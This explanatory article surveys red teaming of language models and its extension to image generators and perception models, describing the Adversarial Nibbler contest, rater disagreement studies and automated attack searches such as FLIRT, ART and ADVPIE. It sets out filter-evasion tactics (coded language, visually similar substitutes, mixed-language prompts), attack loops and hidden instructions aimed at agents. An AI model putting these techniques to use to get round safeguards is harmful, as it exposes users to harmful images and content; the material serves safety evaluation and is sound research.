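# Red teaming image generators, vision models and satellite-image models: what carries over from language models

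## How red teaming of language models works and what it assumes

Red teaming is a structured search for a system's flaws, often from the standpoint of someone who wants the system to fail. In artificial intelligence, the practice developed around language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers write prompts, read the replies and count those the model should not have given. Researchers have since applied the practice to models that generate images, interpret photographs or turn satellite data into maps. Some parts carry over easily, but others assume that the target takes in and produces text, which is easy to overlook when testing only language models.

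The term "red teaming" comes from the US military. In Cold War simulations of the 1960s, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The purpose, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), was to anticipate Soviet threats. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite histories that trace the underlying idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. Computer security borrowed the term for modelling an adversary and mapping a system's weak points from that adversary's perspective.

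A usable definition of red teaming for AI comes from Brundage and colleagues, who call it "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a piece of technology, often done by dedicated teams who try to think and act as an attacker would. The definition is not limited to text, and *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) adopted it for a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to make harmful pictures. Brundage and colleagues say only that red teamers often take the attacker's view, but *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming language models, states that a red teamer intends to bring out bad behaviour and that this intent separates red teaming from ordinary use.

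### The loop, step by step

In each round of red teaming, the tester first decides what the target model should not produce, such as abuse, instructions for a weapon, or somebody's home address. People then write prompts by hand, another model generates them, or a search program alters a prompt until it produces the harmful output. The tester runs each prompt through the target, often several times, because a language model's output is partly random and the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a failure on the next.

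A judge then decides whether the model failed in each reply. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless), a language model with a written rubric, or a simple rule, such as checking whether the reply contains a refusal phrase. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model is judged to have failed. The developer changes the model or its filters, and the tester retries the old prompts and looks for new ones.

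Much of the difficulty in red teaming lies in judging whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest relied on an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt. The team then used eight judges from that literature to score the same 1,040 replies from two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under an attack that adds an automatically generated string to each request. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

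All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, so the whole spread in their results came from the other 112. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while a third classifier and a language-model judge accepted it as parody. Which model looked safer also depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as less safe (4.4% against 1.9%), OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as less safe (7.7% against 3.5%), and human labels showed little difference. The human labels came from one annotator, the first author, and the HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but neither limitation changes the finding that the judges disagreed.

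### From hired testers to models that test models

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances to catch a failure and produced training data. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4.

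Testers made the 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four kinds: a plain language model; the same model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that generated sixteen replies and showed only the two least harmful; and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. Testers rated about 35% of their attempts successful. On an automatic harmlessness score, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, but the other three kinds showed no such trend. The sixteen-reply models were the hardest to attack, though the team thought this might be because they tended to evade the question.

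The 35% figure is uncertain because the team left "harmful" undefined and let the testers decide. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, they and the original testers agreed only weakly. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no version. Coverage was also uneven. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, and some testers reused a single template because they were paid per task. The team saw no attempts to get malicious code out of the models, although the models' training data included code.

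*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, automated both the writing of test questions and the judging of answers. One language model wrote the questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier labelled each answer as offensive or not. The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. Given a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, it produced half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

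The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for eliciting offensive replies, and the rate of such replies rose above 40%. Training had settled on one pattern that worked, and 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". A high attack success rate can therefore reflect many different failures or one failure repeated many times, and Perez and colleagues reported the variety of the questions alongside the rate. They also acknowledged that the procedure misses any offensive reply the classifier wrongly passes as harmless.

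### The loop in 2026

Developers now automate much of this testing. Anthropic (2026) describes how it tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, on questions about elections. The first test had 600 single requests that followed patterns of real use, 300 of them harmful and 300 legitimate. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would pass the test. In a second test, another AI model, following instructions from the company's policy experts, played a user who tried over several messages to get forbidden help. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations when testers reached it through the developer interface, compared with 93% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

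Agents are models that act on a computer as well as reply. They need another kind of test because attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. For these attacks, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which is 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 7.1% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.5% per attempt, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the rate.

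People still do some of the red teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a larger model, mentions crowdworkers who do adversarial testing, outside testers, and a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards. For the last step, fixing and testing again, OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods on its GPT-6 Astra, then tested the model with its newest automated attackers. Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house.

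### One term, many activities

Red teaming may not be a single activity. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six publicly documented exercises and 104 research papers, and found no consensus on who should red team, for what purpose, or what should happen afterwards. Crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises with experts ran for six or seven months. Some testers could only send prompts, but others had access to a version without guardrails or to all the model's parameters. Sixty-nine of the papers covered only harms that people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data.

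All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which counts in favour of red teaming. None ended in a decision to withhold the model.

Their subtitle asks whether red teaming is "security theater", a display of precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They think red teaming is useful but object to treating it as the answer to every worry about AI. They point out that a 2023 US executive order mentioned it eight times but did not specify who should take part, with what resources, or who must act on the findings.

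They propose a bank of questions for before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model is under test and against what threat, who is on the team and what that team might overlook, how much time and access the testers have, who sees the report, and who has to fix the problems it describes. They want every report to state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the fixes that followed and any other evaluations of the same model. They also want red teaming used alongside audits and impact assessments. The questions are a starting point and had not yet been evaluated. The survey also relies on what companies had disclosed, so it may undercount red teaming that companies kept private.

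### Seven assumptions

Despite that variety, red teaming of language models mostly makes the same seven assumptions. The list is a synthesis, and none of the authors above presents it in this form.

1. The input is something a user types. Perez and colleagues insisted on well-formed questions, because strings of nonsense characters would not represent the failures that users meet. Hidden instructions in a web page already strain this assumption, and a satellite image has no author at all.

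2. A person can read a changed input and compare it with the original. Anyone who rewords a request can see whether it is still the same request. A change to the pixels of a photograph may be too small to notice.

3. The judge can see the harm in the output. With an insult this is easy. It is harder with technical instructions: Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their crowdworkers understood enough chemistry to tell a working drug recipe from a useless one. A wrong map can look exactly like a right one.

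4. One output proves a failure. A single leaked phone number is enough. Bias is the old exception, even in text. Perez and colleagues found groups of people whom the chatbot discussed more offensively than others, but only on average over many questions, and Anthropic checks political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides.

5. The tester may lawfully produce the failure. Ganguli's team could elicit, store and publish tens of thousands of unpleasant conversations. Some pictures are a crime to make, whatever the purpose.

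6. Someone wants the system to fail. An attacker's mindset is a useful thing to adopt where attackers exist. Cloud, shadow and unfamiliar terrain cause errors in a map without anyone's help.

7. The fault lies in the model. After a failure the developer retrains the model or adds a filter. Sometimes the judge is at fault instead: in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human labels did not count, and 32 of those were apparently refusals. With maps, the reference data against which a tester scores the output may be wrong.

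Most of this also applies to vision-language models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which take pictures as well as text but answer in text. The judge still evaluates text, so the same classifiers, rubrics and refusal rules apply. The assumptions about the input no longer hold. Feffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a picture to a harmful question made a harmful answer more likely, and others in which changes to an image that a person inspecting it would not notice led a model to reply with misinformation or a malicious web address.

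### Image generators, perception models and satellite sensors

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, makes pictures from a text prompt. Many are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise that has been added to pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce a very large number of pictures. Filters may check the prompt before generation and the picture afterwards. Testers still write text prompts, but the output to be judged is a picture, so a rule that searches for phrases of refusal doesn't help. The range of harms also differs. Ganguli and colleagues did not consider copyright and trademarks in their study of text, but they note that the experts who red teamed DALL-E 2 had a category for them.

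A perception model takes an image or other sensor data and returns a label, an outline or a measurement. One model may name what a photograph shows, and another may draw boxes around the cars in it. A segmentation model produces a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object or class. Perception models usually have no content policy to break and no way to refuse, so they return an answer for almost any input, including a blurred or irrelevant one. A failure is an answer that differs from the reference data, which are the labels or measurements that people hold to be correct for that scene. Testers look for failures by choosing and altering the images they give the model.

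Satellite sensors record data that people cannot see directly. Besides the red, green and blue light that an ordinary camera records, they often record other spectral bands (ranges of wavelengths), such as the near infrared, where open water is dark and healthy vegetation is bright. Hyperspectral instruments record a hundred or more narrow bands, and radar sensors record echoes of their own signal. One pixel may cover ten or thirty metres of ground. Developers train geospatial foundation models on large archives of such data, then adapt them to particular mapping tasks. Researchers tested the flood maps of one such model, Prithvi, on 19 floods. To check a flood map, a tester needs to know where the water was that day, and often the best available evidence is itself an interpretation of a different image.

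### Scoring a mask

A mask is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so testers measure how much it overlaps with the reference data. Suppose a model marks 100 pixels of a scene as water, 80 pixels are actually water, and 60 pixels are in both sets. The model has wrongly marked 40 pixels as water and missed 20 pixels of water.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the marked pixels that are truly water | 60 / 100 = 0.60 |
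| Recall | Share of the true water that the model marked | 60 / 80 = 0.75 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Area that both masks share, divided by the area that either covers | 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.50 |

Precision and recall are each easy to game on their own. A model that marks the whole scene as water, for example, has perfect recall. F1 and IoU are both low when either precision or recall is low. For a single scene they always rank two masks the same way, since IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1). But IoU is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, so one study's F1 can't be compared directly with another's IoU. Simple accuracy, the share of all pixels labeled correctly, is close to useless when water is rare. In a scene of 10,000 pixels, the mask above is 99.4% accurate, and a mask that marks no water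 is 99.2% accurate.

To turn these numbers into an attack success rate, a tester must choose a cutoff, for example by counting every mask with an IoU below 0.5 as a failure, and the rate depends on that choice. The same problem arises with text. Wan and colleagues used one judge's scores from 1 to 5 and got a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when they counted only the top score.

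## Adversarial Nibbler: harmless prompts that produce harmful pictures

Testing an image generator, like testing a chatbot, begins with a typed prompt. Developers can block many requests for forbidden pictures by checking the words in the prompt. Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest that opened in July 2023, looked for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful pictures. Quaye and colleagues, who ran the contest, call these prompts implicitly adversarial.

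The person who types such a prompt may or may not mean harm. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) described an early design in which participants could enter "ostensibly benign" or "intentionally subversive" prompts. Both kinds matter to a developer, because an innocent user can also get a disturbing picture. OpenAI had already named a similar problem, "spurious content", when it released DALL-E 2, and acknowledged that it had done little testing for it.

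### How the contest worked

A participant typed a prompt on a website and saw up to 12 pictures in random order. The pictures came from five models, DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, but the site did not show which model made each one. The models ran with some safety filtering, as they would for the public. If no picture was harmful, the participant could change the prompt and try again. If one was, the participant selected it and answered four questions: what tactic the prompt used, how to reword the prompt so that it described the picture plainly, what harm the picture showed, and which group of people it targeted.

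The contest had four categories of harm, and participants could also describe a harm that fitted none of them:

- sexually explicit imagery, meaning nudity or sexual conduct
- violent or graphic imagery, meaning vivid and realistic violence, blood or injury
- stereotypes and bias, meaning over-generalised pictures of social groups
- hate symbols, hate groups and harassment

In the first round, from 1 July to 10 October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 made at least one submission. The full dataset has over 10,000 prompt-picture pairs, which safety classifiers labelled. Participants submitted 1,518 of them as failures, and human annotators labelled those.

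Five raters judged each submission. The participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, plus a bonus for variety in tactics, harms and wording. The bonus was meant to prevent the repetition that Ganguli's team had seen when it paid crowdworkers per task. Participation was uneven, with one participant trying about 7,000 prompts and making 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues included only a random sample of that person's work in their analysis.

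### Why checking the prompt is not enough

Participants labelled their own tactics and could choose more than one label.

| Tactic | What a check on the words would find | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| No concrete attack | An ordinary request | 50.1% |
| Sensitive terms | A word for a religion, nationality or other group, harmless in most prompts | 23.9% |
| Visual similarity | A harmless thing that looks like a harmful one | 14.0% |
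| Unsafe combination of safe concepts | Several words, each harmless | 10.9% |
| Coded language or symbols | A term with a second meaning that only some readers know | 9.8% |
| Other | Various | 5.9% |

A longer list of banned terms would help with coded language, but much less with the other tactics. A red liquid can look like blood in a picture whatever the prompt calls it. In half of the submissions, the participant could not name any tactic.

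The free-text answers revealed more patterns. The models often ignored words such as "not", so a prompt that ruled something out could still produce a picture of it. When a phrase was vague, such as "Friday prayers", the model filled in the details from its built-in assumptions. Other prompts depended on religious rules or cultural meanings that the models did not represent.

Quaye and colleagues ran the submitted prompts through five proprietary text classifiers and counted a prompt as flagged if any of the five gave a high probability of harm. The classifiers passed about 69% of the prompts that the human raters considered unsafe. A better classifier could catch more of those, but even one that matched the raters perfectly would miss failures that appear only in the picture. By the published figures, about 60% of the prompts that the raters considered safe came with a picture that they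 judged unsafe. This 60% is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because participants submitted only pictures that they thought harmful.

### How far the judges agreed

The team recruited 14 professional raters with safety training. About 10% of the items each rater saw were test items with known answers, and the raters' judgements matched those answers 92% of the time for pictures and 82% for prompts. One rater scored below 75% on prompts, partly because they answered "unsure" more often than the others. The team kept that rater's judgements, treating them as legitimate disagreement. Because test items need a clear answer in advance, these scores are good evidence that the raters were careful but weak evidence of how they handled difficult cases.

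The difficult cases were mostly stereotypes. The table gives the number of submissions that participants and raters placed in each category.

| Harm | Participants | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

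Participants and raters largely agreed about how many pictures were sexually explicit, but participants reported 407 stereotypes and a majority of raters identified only three. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experience shape what they recognise as a stereotype. The interface may also have contributed, because a participant saw up to 12 pictures side by side and could notice that they all showed the same kind of person, while a rater saw one picture. The team acknowledges that the dataset covers harms in single pictures and not harms that appear only across many.

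Participants and raters differed even more on the question about targeted groups. Participants said that 86 pictures targeted people by body type, while at least three raters per picture said the same about 1,351. Perhaps the raters marked every attribute they could see in a picture, whether or not it demeaned anyone.

A majority of raters judged about 29% of the submitted pictures safe. The raters were also less convinced than the participants that the prompts were harmless, and nearly half of the prompts did not get a majority for "safe". When both judgements are combined, only about 31% of submissions met the contest's definition of a safe prompt with an unsafe picture. The raters judged each picture before its prompt, which may have made innocent phrases look suspicious.

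Automatic judges did better on pictures than on prompts. A set of seven proprietary image classifiers agreed with the majority of raters on 86% of pictures. Most of that success came from nudity. The classifiers caught 99.5% of the unsafe pictures in the sexual category, 59% in the violent category and 24% in the stereotype category, though the last figure is based on only 21 pictures. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which compares a picture with 17 preset concepts, caught 40% of all the pictures raters considered unsafe.

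The choice of text classifier made an even bigger difference. On the same submitted prompts, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, flagged 0.3%, the proprietary set flagged 23%, and an open classifier trained on Reddit posts flagged 54%. Wan and colleagues found that results for text replies also depended on the judge, but varied much less.

### Raters with different backgrounds

If people disagree about a picture because of who they are, a small panel of similar raters will miss some harms. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?* with 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. Raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each pair, scoring on a five-point scale how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would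 find it.

Agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.24 out of 1. The team had deliberately chosen pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on, so agreement would probably be higher for a random selection.

Raters' backgrounds affected their scores, though usually only modestly. If a woman and a man score the same picture, the probability that the woman gives the higher score is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. The largest gap between age groups was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.503. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same raters, gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4: 1.20 for Black raters against 0.77 for White raters, and 1.08 for women against 0.85 for men. The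 gaps narrowed when raters judged the harm to others.

Comparing raters only by age or only by ethnicity would also have missed how distinct some groups' views were. The team divided the agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means the group has no distinct view. Women as a whole scored 1.04, Black raters 1.12, and Black raters from Generation Z (aged 18 to 27) almost 1.4.

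To see whether this would change the result of a real test, the team simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pairs that the other panels passed. That is about 6%, which matters to a developer looking for rare failures.

The new raters also flagged many bias pairs that the contest's trained raters had passed. Much of that gap comes from how the team chose the pairs. It gave first priority to pairs with three "unsafe" votes out of six. One of those votes came from the original participant, who by design had voted "unsafe", so only two of the five trained raters had voted "unsafe" and the majority had already passed the pair. Two open classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed much of the bias that the new raters saw. The evidence against them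 is stronger than the evidence against the trained raters, because the classifiers played no part in the selection.

Simulating the raters with a language model did not work well. When the team told a small Gemma model to answer as a member of a given group, its scores correlated with that group's real scores at only about 0.23. Without the instruction, the correlation was close to zero.

### Testers from Africa and India

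No one in Africa entered a prompt in the first round. The organisers held the second round in Sub-Saharan Africa from October 2023 to January 2024, with developer events in Ghana and Nigeria and a gathering in Lagos. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that 83 of the round's 111 participants came from the region, representing 14 countries, and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts used African languages, including Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili, Hausa and Pidgin English.

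One picture from that round showed a cat's eye. Some participants considered it potentially unsafe because people in their communities associate cats with witchcraft, and the picture could frighten children. None of the four categories covers this harm, and a rater from elsewhere would probably miss it.

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) followed the same approach on a much larger scale. They kept the Nibbler interface and worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Students submitted 26,139 pairs, and local faculty, who were more likely than a distant panel to know the context, checked them. The work was hard on the testers, and about 39% of the students in Punjab saw a counsellor the project paid for.

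Many of the failures were cultural mistakes. When prompted for a surgeon from the Ewe, an ethnic group in Ghana, one model drew a White man operating on a sheep. Other models replaced regional Indian dishes with burgers and chips. Participants also objected to pictures that broke a local rule, such as Ga fishermen in Ghana fishing on a Tuesday, even though the prompt had specified that scene. The team leaves open what a model should do in such cases.

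ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier, rated 55.5% of the submitted pictures safe. It checks for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, none of which covers most cultural harms. Even in these categories, its ratings often differed from the participants' labels, and it passed 85% of the pictures they had labelled sexually explicit. It is impossible to know how many of those labels were too strict without a further check.

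The project also examined prompts that mix English with another language. About a quarter of the prompts that Perspective API flagged in English translation were not flagged in their original mixed-language form. The team sees this as a weakness that attackers could use. But almost as many prompts were flagged only in their original form, so mixing languages made the filter inconsistent while the overall share of flagged prompts stayed at about 21%.

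### Twelve pictures from one prompt

Because one prompt can give many different pictures, the chance of finding a failure depends on how many the tester draws. Suppose each picture has a 2% chance of being harmful and the draws are independent. The chance that all 12 are harmless is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 78.5%. The chance of at least one harmful picture is the remaining 21.5%:

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹² = 0.215

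For the same model, one study could report that 2% of pictures were harmful and another that 21.5% of prompts failed. With 50 pictures per prompt, the second figure would be 63.6%.

Converting between the per-picture and per-prompt rates is safe only if the draws are independent and every prompt carries the same risk. If one prompt in ten has a 20% chance of producing a harmful picture each time and the other nine have no risk, the average is still 2% per picture, but only 9.3% of prompts produce at least one harmful picture in 12. A report should therefore give both rates and the number of pictures per prompt.

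Adversarial Nibbler cannot provide either rate. Participants submitted about one in ten of the different prompts they tried, but they kept rewording prompts until something went wrong, and the 12 pictures came from several models with different filters.

### What depends on the models of 2023

The five models are now out of date. Quaye and colleagues did not publish separate results for each model, partly to avoid publicizing weak points and partly because the companies could change their filters during the contest. They advise against using the dataset to rank models.

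Some findings are specific to those models and the classifiers of the time, and could all differ for a newer generator. These include which wordings worked, how often the models ignored "not", how the failures divided among the four harms, and how many the classifiers caught. *Going PLACES* appeared in 2026 but used Stable Diffusion versions of similar age and older Google models such as Imagen 2, so it does not show how today's generators behave either.

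The findings about the method should stay relevant longer than the results for particular models. Checking the prompt cannot detect harmful content that the model adds to the picture. People judging the pictures may agree about nudity but disagree about stereotypes, and the number of pictures generated affects the result for any model.

### Expanding human prompts with language models

Human testers are inventive but slow, and a model that writes tests can settle on one pattern, as Perez and colleagues saw with the word "invisible". In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to combine human and model-written tests. They took 1,000 prompts from the Nibbler rounds, 250 for each type of harm, and identified seven tactics in the participants' notes. Four language models then each wrote five variations of every prompt for every tactic, which gave 20 candidates per prompt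 and tactic. A program grouped each set of 20 by meaning and kept four that differed from one another.

The process produced 27,650 new prompts instead of the planned 28,000 because the language models refused some requests. It took about 12 hours of computing, while the original contest took months. The team ran the prompts on nearly the same set of older image generators, making one picture per prompt with each model. They used three classifiers to judge the pictures: NudeNet, which detects nudity, Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and Q16, which detects a wider range of inappropriate content. For comparison, they used two other sets of prompts, one written from the human prompts without the tactics and one from the tactics without the human prompts.

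| Set of prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Different places named | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Human prompts only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Tactics only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Human prompts and tactics | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

The percentages are the shares of pictures that each classifier flagged. Compared with the human set, the expanded set's rate was a quarter lower on NudeNet, more than a third lower on Q16 and more than twice as high on the Stable Diffusion filter, though the team describes the two sets' success rates as comparable. The team also scored the sets differently. For the human set, it scored the pictures that participants had picked out as harmful, often from a choice of 12. For the expanded set, it scored every picture. This favours the human prompts,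 so the new ones may be more effective than the table suggests. Each classifier flagged fewer than half of the pictures that people had chosen as harmful.

The gain in variety is easier to believe, though its size is misleading. Entropy rises when a set names more places and mentions them more evenly. The human set's entropy of 5.28 corresponds to about 39 equally common places, and the expanded set's 7.48 to about 179. But the expanded set is almost 28 times as large, and one of the seven tactics is to change the place in the prompt. The tactics-only set is a fairer comparison because it has 1,050 prompts, about as many as the human set. It names a little over twice as many places as the human set.

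A language model can also easily move a scene to Ghana without knowing much about the country. The objection to fishing on a Tuesday came from a participant there. *From Seed to Harvest* acknowledges that language models learn mainly from English text and that some of the new prompts may rely on stereotypes.

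## Automated search in image generators

An automated search uses each picture to choose the next prompt. One model writes a prompt, the image generator draws it, a judge scores the picture, and the score goes back to the first model. By contrast, when Quaye and colleagues used language models to expand human prompts, the models wrote every variation before anyone had seen a picture.

Perez and colleagues built much the same loop for chatbots, but images complicate it. The tester wants prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images, so the search needs one check on the prompt and another on the image. A text-only attacking model also cannot examine the images the target produces.

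### The search as an optimisation

Let x be a prompt, z the random noise from which a picture starts, and G(x, z) the picture that the generator makes from them. A text check c(x) returns 0 for a harmless prompt and 1 for a harmful one. An image judge h returns 1 for a harmful picture and 0 for a harmless one. The tester looks for prompts that

maximise F(x) = average over z of h(G(x, z)), subject to c(x) = 0.

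F(x) is the share of a prompt's pictures that the judge labels as harmful. Because c and h are usually classifiers, a prompt can also score well when one of them is wrong.

Testers can only estimate F(x) from a few pictures, and even a prompt that rarely produces harmful pictures will sometimes produce one. A search that tries thousands of prompts will therefore flag many that produced one by chance. Generating new pictures from the flagged prompts would show which ones often produce harmful pictures.

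With access to a generator's parameters, a tester can calculate which edits to a prompt would change the picture in a given way. The searches described here are black-box: the tester can only send prompts and receive pictures, and so has to try one wording after another. The formula also scores one prompt at a time, but a developer wants to find many different failures. For a perception model, the search would run over images instead of prompts.

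### What a text-only agent lacks

A language model that attacks a chatbot can read the reply and see whether it was a refusal, a misunderstanding or a near miss. When the target is an image generator, a text-only attacker receives only the judge's score. A score of 0.3 might mean that the generator ignored half the prompt, or that it drew everything but harmlessly. The score also doesn't show which words affected the picture.

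*ART* (2024) uses two models. A vision-language model receives the prompt and picture and outputs advice, which a text-only language model uses to rewrite the prompt. The search starts from "a pic of a cat", a category of harm and some keywords. Both models needed training on about 15,600 prompts from a public gallery. Three text detectors had passed these prompts, but at least one of three image detectors had flagged the resulting pictures. ART succeeded in 56% to 63% of attempts on three open image generators.

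### FLIRT: successful prompts become examples

An earlier system, *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), worked without showing the attacking model any pictures. It used in-context learning, in which a language model continues a pattern from examples in its prompt. GPT-Neo, a small open language model, received an instruction and four handwritten examples, then wrote a new prompt. The target generated an image from it, and two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, scored the image. If either classifier flagged the image, the new prompt could replace one of the examples.

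The Amazon team tried four rules for replacing examples. A queue dropped the oldest example each time, so the handwritten ones soon disappeared and the search could drift from its original aim. A stack replaced only the newest example. A scoring rule replaced an example only if doing so raised the total score of the set, and a fourth rule combined scoring with the stack.

The baseline, stochastic few-shot, came from Perez and colleagues. It generated 1,000 prompts, sampled examples from them, favoring those with high scores, and used these examples to generate 1,000 more. Unlike FLIRT, it did not keep updating its examples.

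Each search ran for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting examples. The targets were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four versions with increasingly strong safety guidance. The table gives the share of prompts whose pictures a classifier flagged, with the share of unique prompts in brackets.

| Target | Scoring | Scoring and stack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% (57.1%) | 69.7% (97.3%) | 33.6% (97.8%) |
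| Weak guidance | 79.4% (71.6%) | 68.2% (97.1%) | 34.4% (97.3%) |
| Medium guidance | 90.8% (30.8%) | 56.3% (95.1%) | 23.9% (98.7%) |
| Strong guidance | 84.6% (38.1%) | 41.8% (91.9%) | 18.6% (99.1%) |
| Maximum guidance | 41.0% (88.8%) | 34.6% (96.8%) | 14.1% (98.0%) |

The scoring rule had the highest success rate on four of the five targets (the queue did slightly better on the last, at 46.7%), but it often repeated prompts. On the medium version, 30.8% of its prompts were unique. If "unique" means distinct, the rule tried about 308 different prompts in 1,000 attempts, so it found at most 308 different failures despite a success rate of 90.8%. Scoring with a stack succeeded only 56.3% of the time but must have found at least 514 different failures.

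Mehrabi and colleagues could also reward diversity directly. In the scoring rule, the total became

λ₁ × effectiveness + λ₂ × diversity,

where effectiveness adds up the two classifiers' scores and diversity measures how much the examples differ in meaning. Increasing λ₂ made the prompts more varied and less successful.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the language model that writes the prompts. On the version with weak guidance, the scoring rule succeeded 86.6% of the time with BLOOM, another open model, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique. With Falcon, a third model, it succeeded 95.4% of the time, and 90.5% of the prompts were unique. These two runs used one set of starting examples, and success rates in the main experiment varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points for scoring on plain Stable Diffusion.

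*ART* criticises FLIRT for relying only on feedback from the pictures, which leads it to produce highly toxic prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues had already tested a penalty for prompts that Perspective API rated toxic. On plain Stable Diffusion, the penalty cut the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 93.2% to 53.6%. Much of the original success had therefore come from prompts that a text check could catch.

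### ADVPIE: an agent that receives the pictures

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents ADVPIE, which gives the attacking model both the picture and a written assessment of it. The "policy agent" that writes prompts is LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, an open vision-language model. The "judge agent" is Gemma3-4B, another small open model that accepts images. Neither needs further training.

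The judge agent assesses the prompt and the picture separately, giving each a label (safe or unsafe), a score from −1 to 1, a category of harm and a reason. The policy agent also receives the earlier prompts that produced the most harmful pictures, as examples of what has worked across the whole search. A comparison of the last two attempts shows it whether the latest change helped.

ADVPIE then combines the two scores:

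combined score = 0.8 × picture harmfulness − 0.2 × prompt harmfulness.

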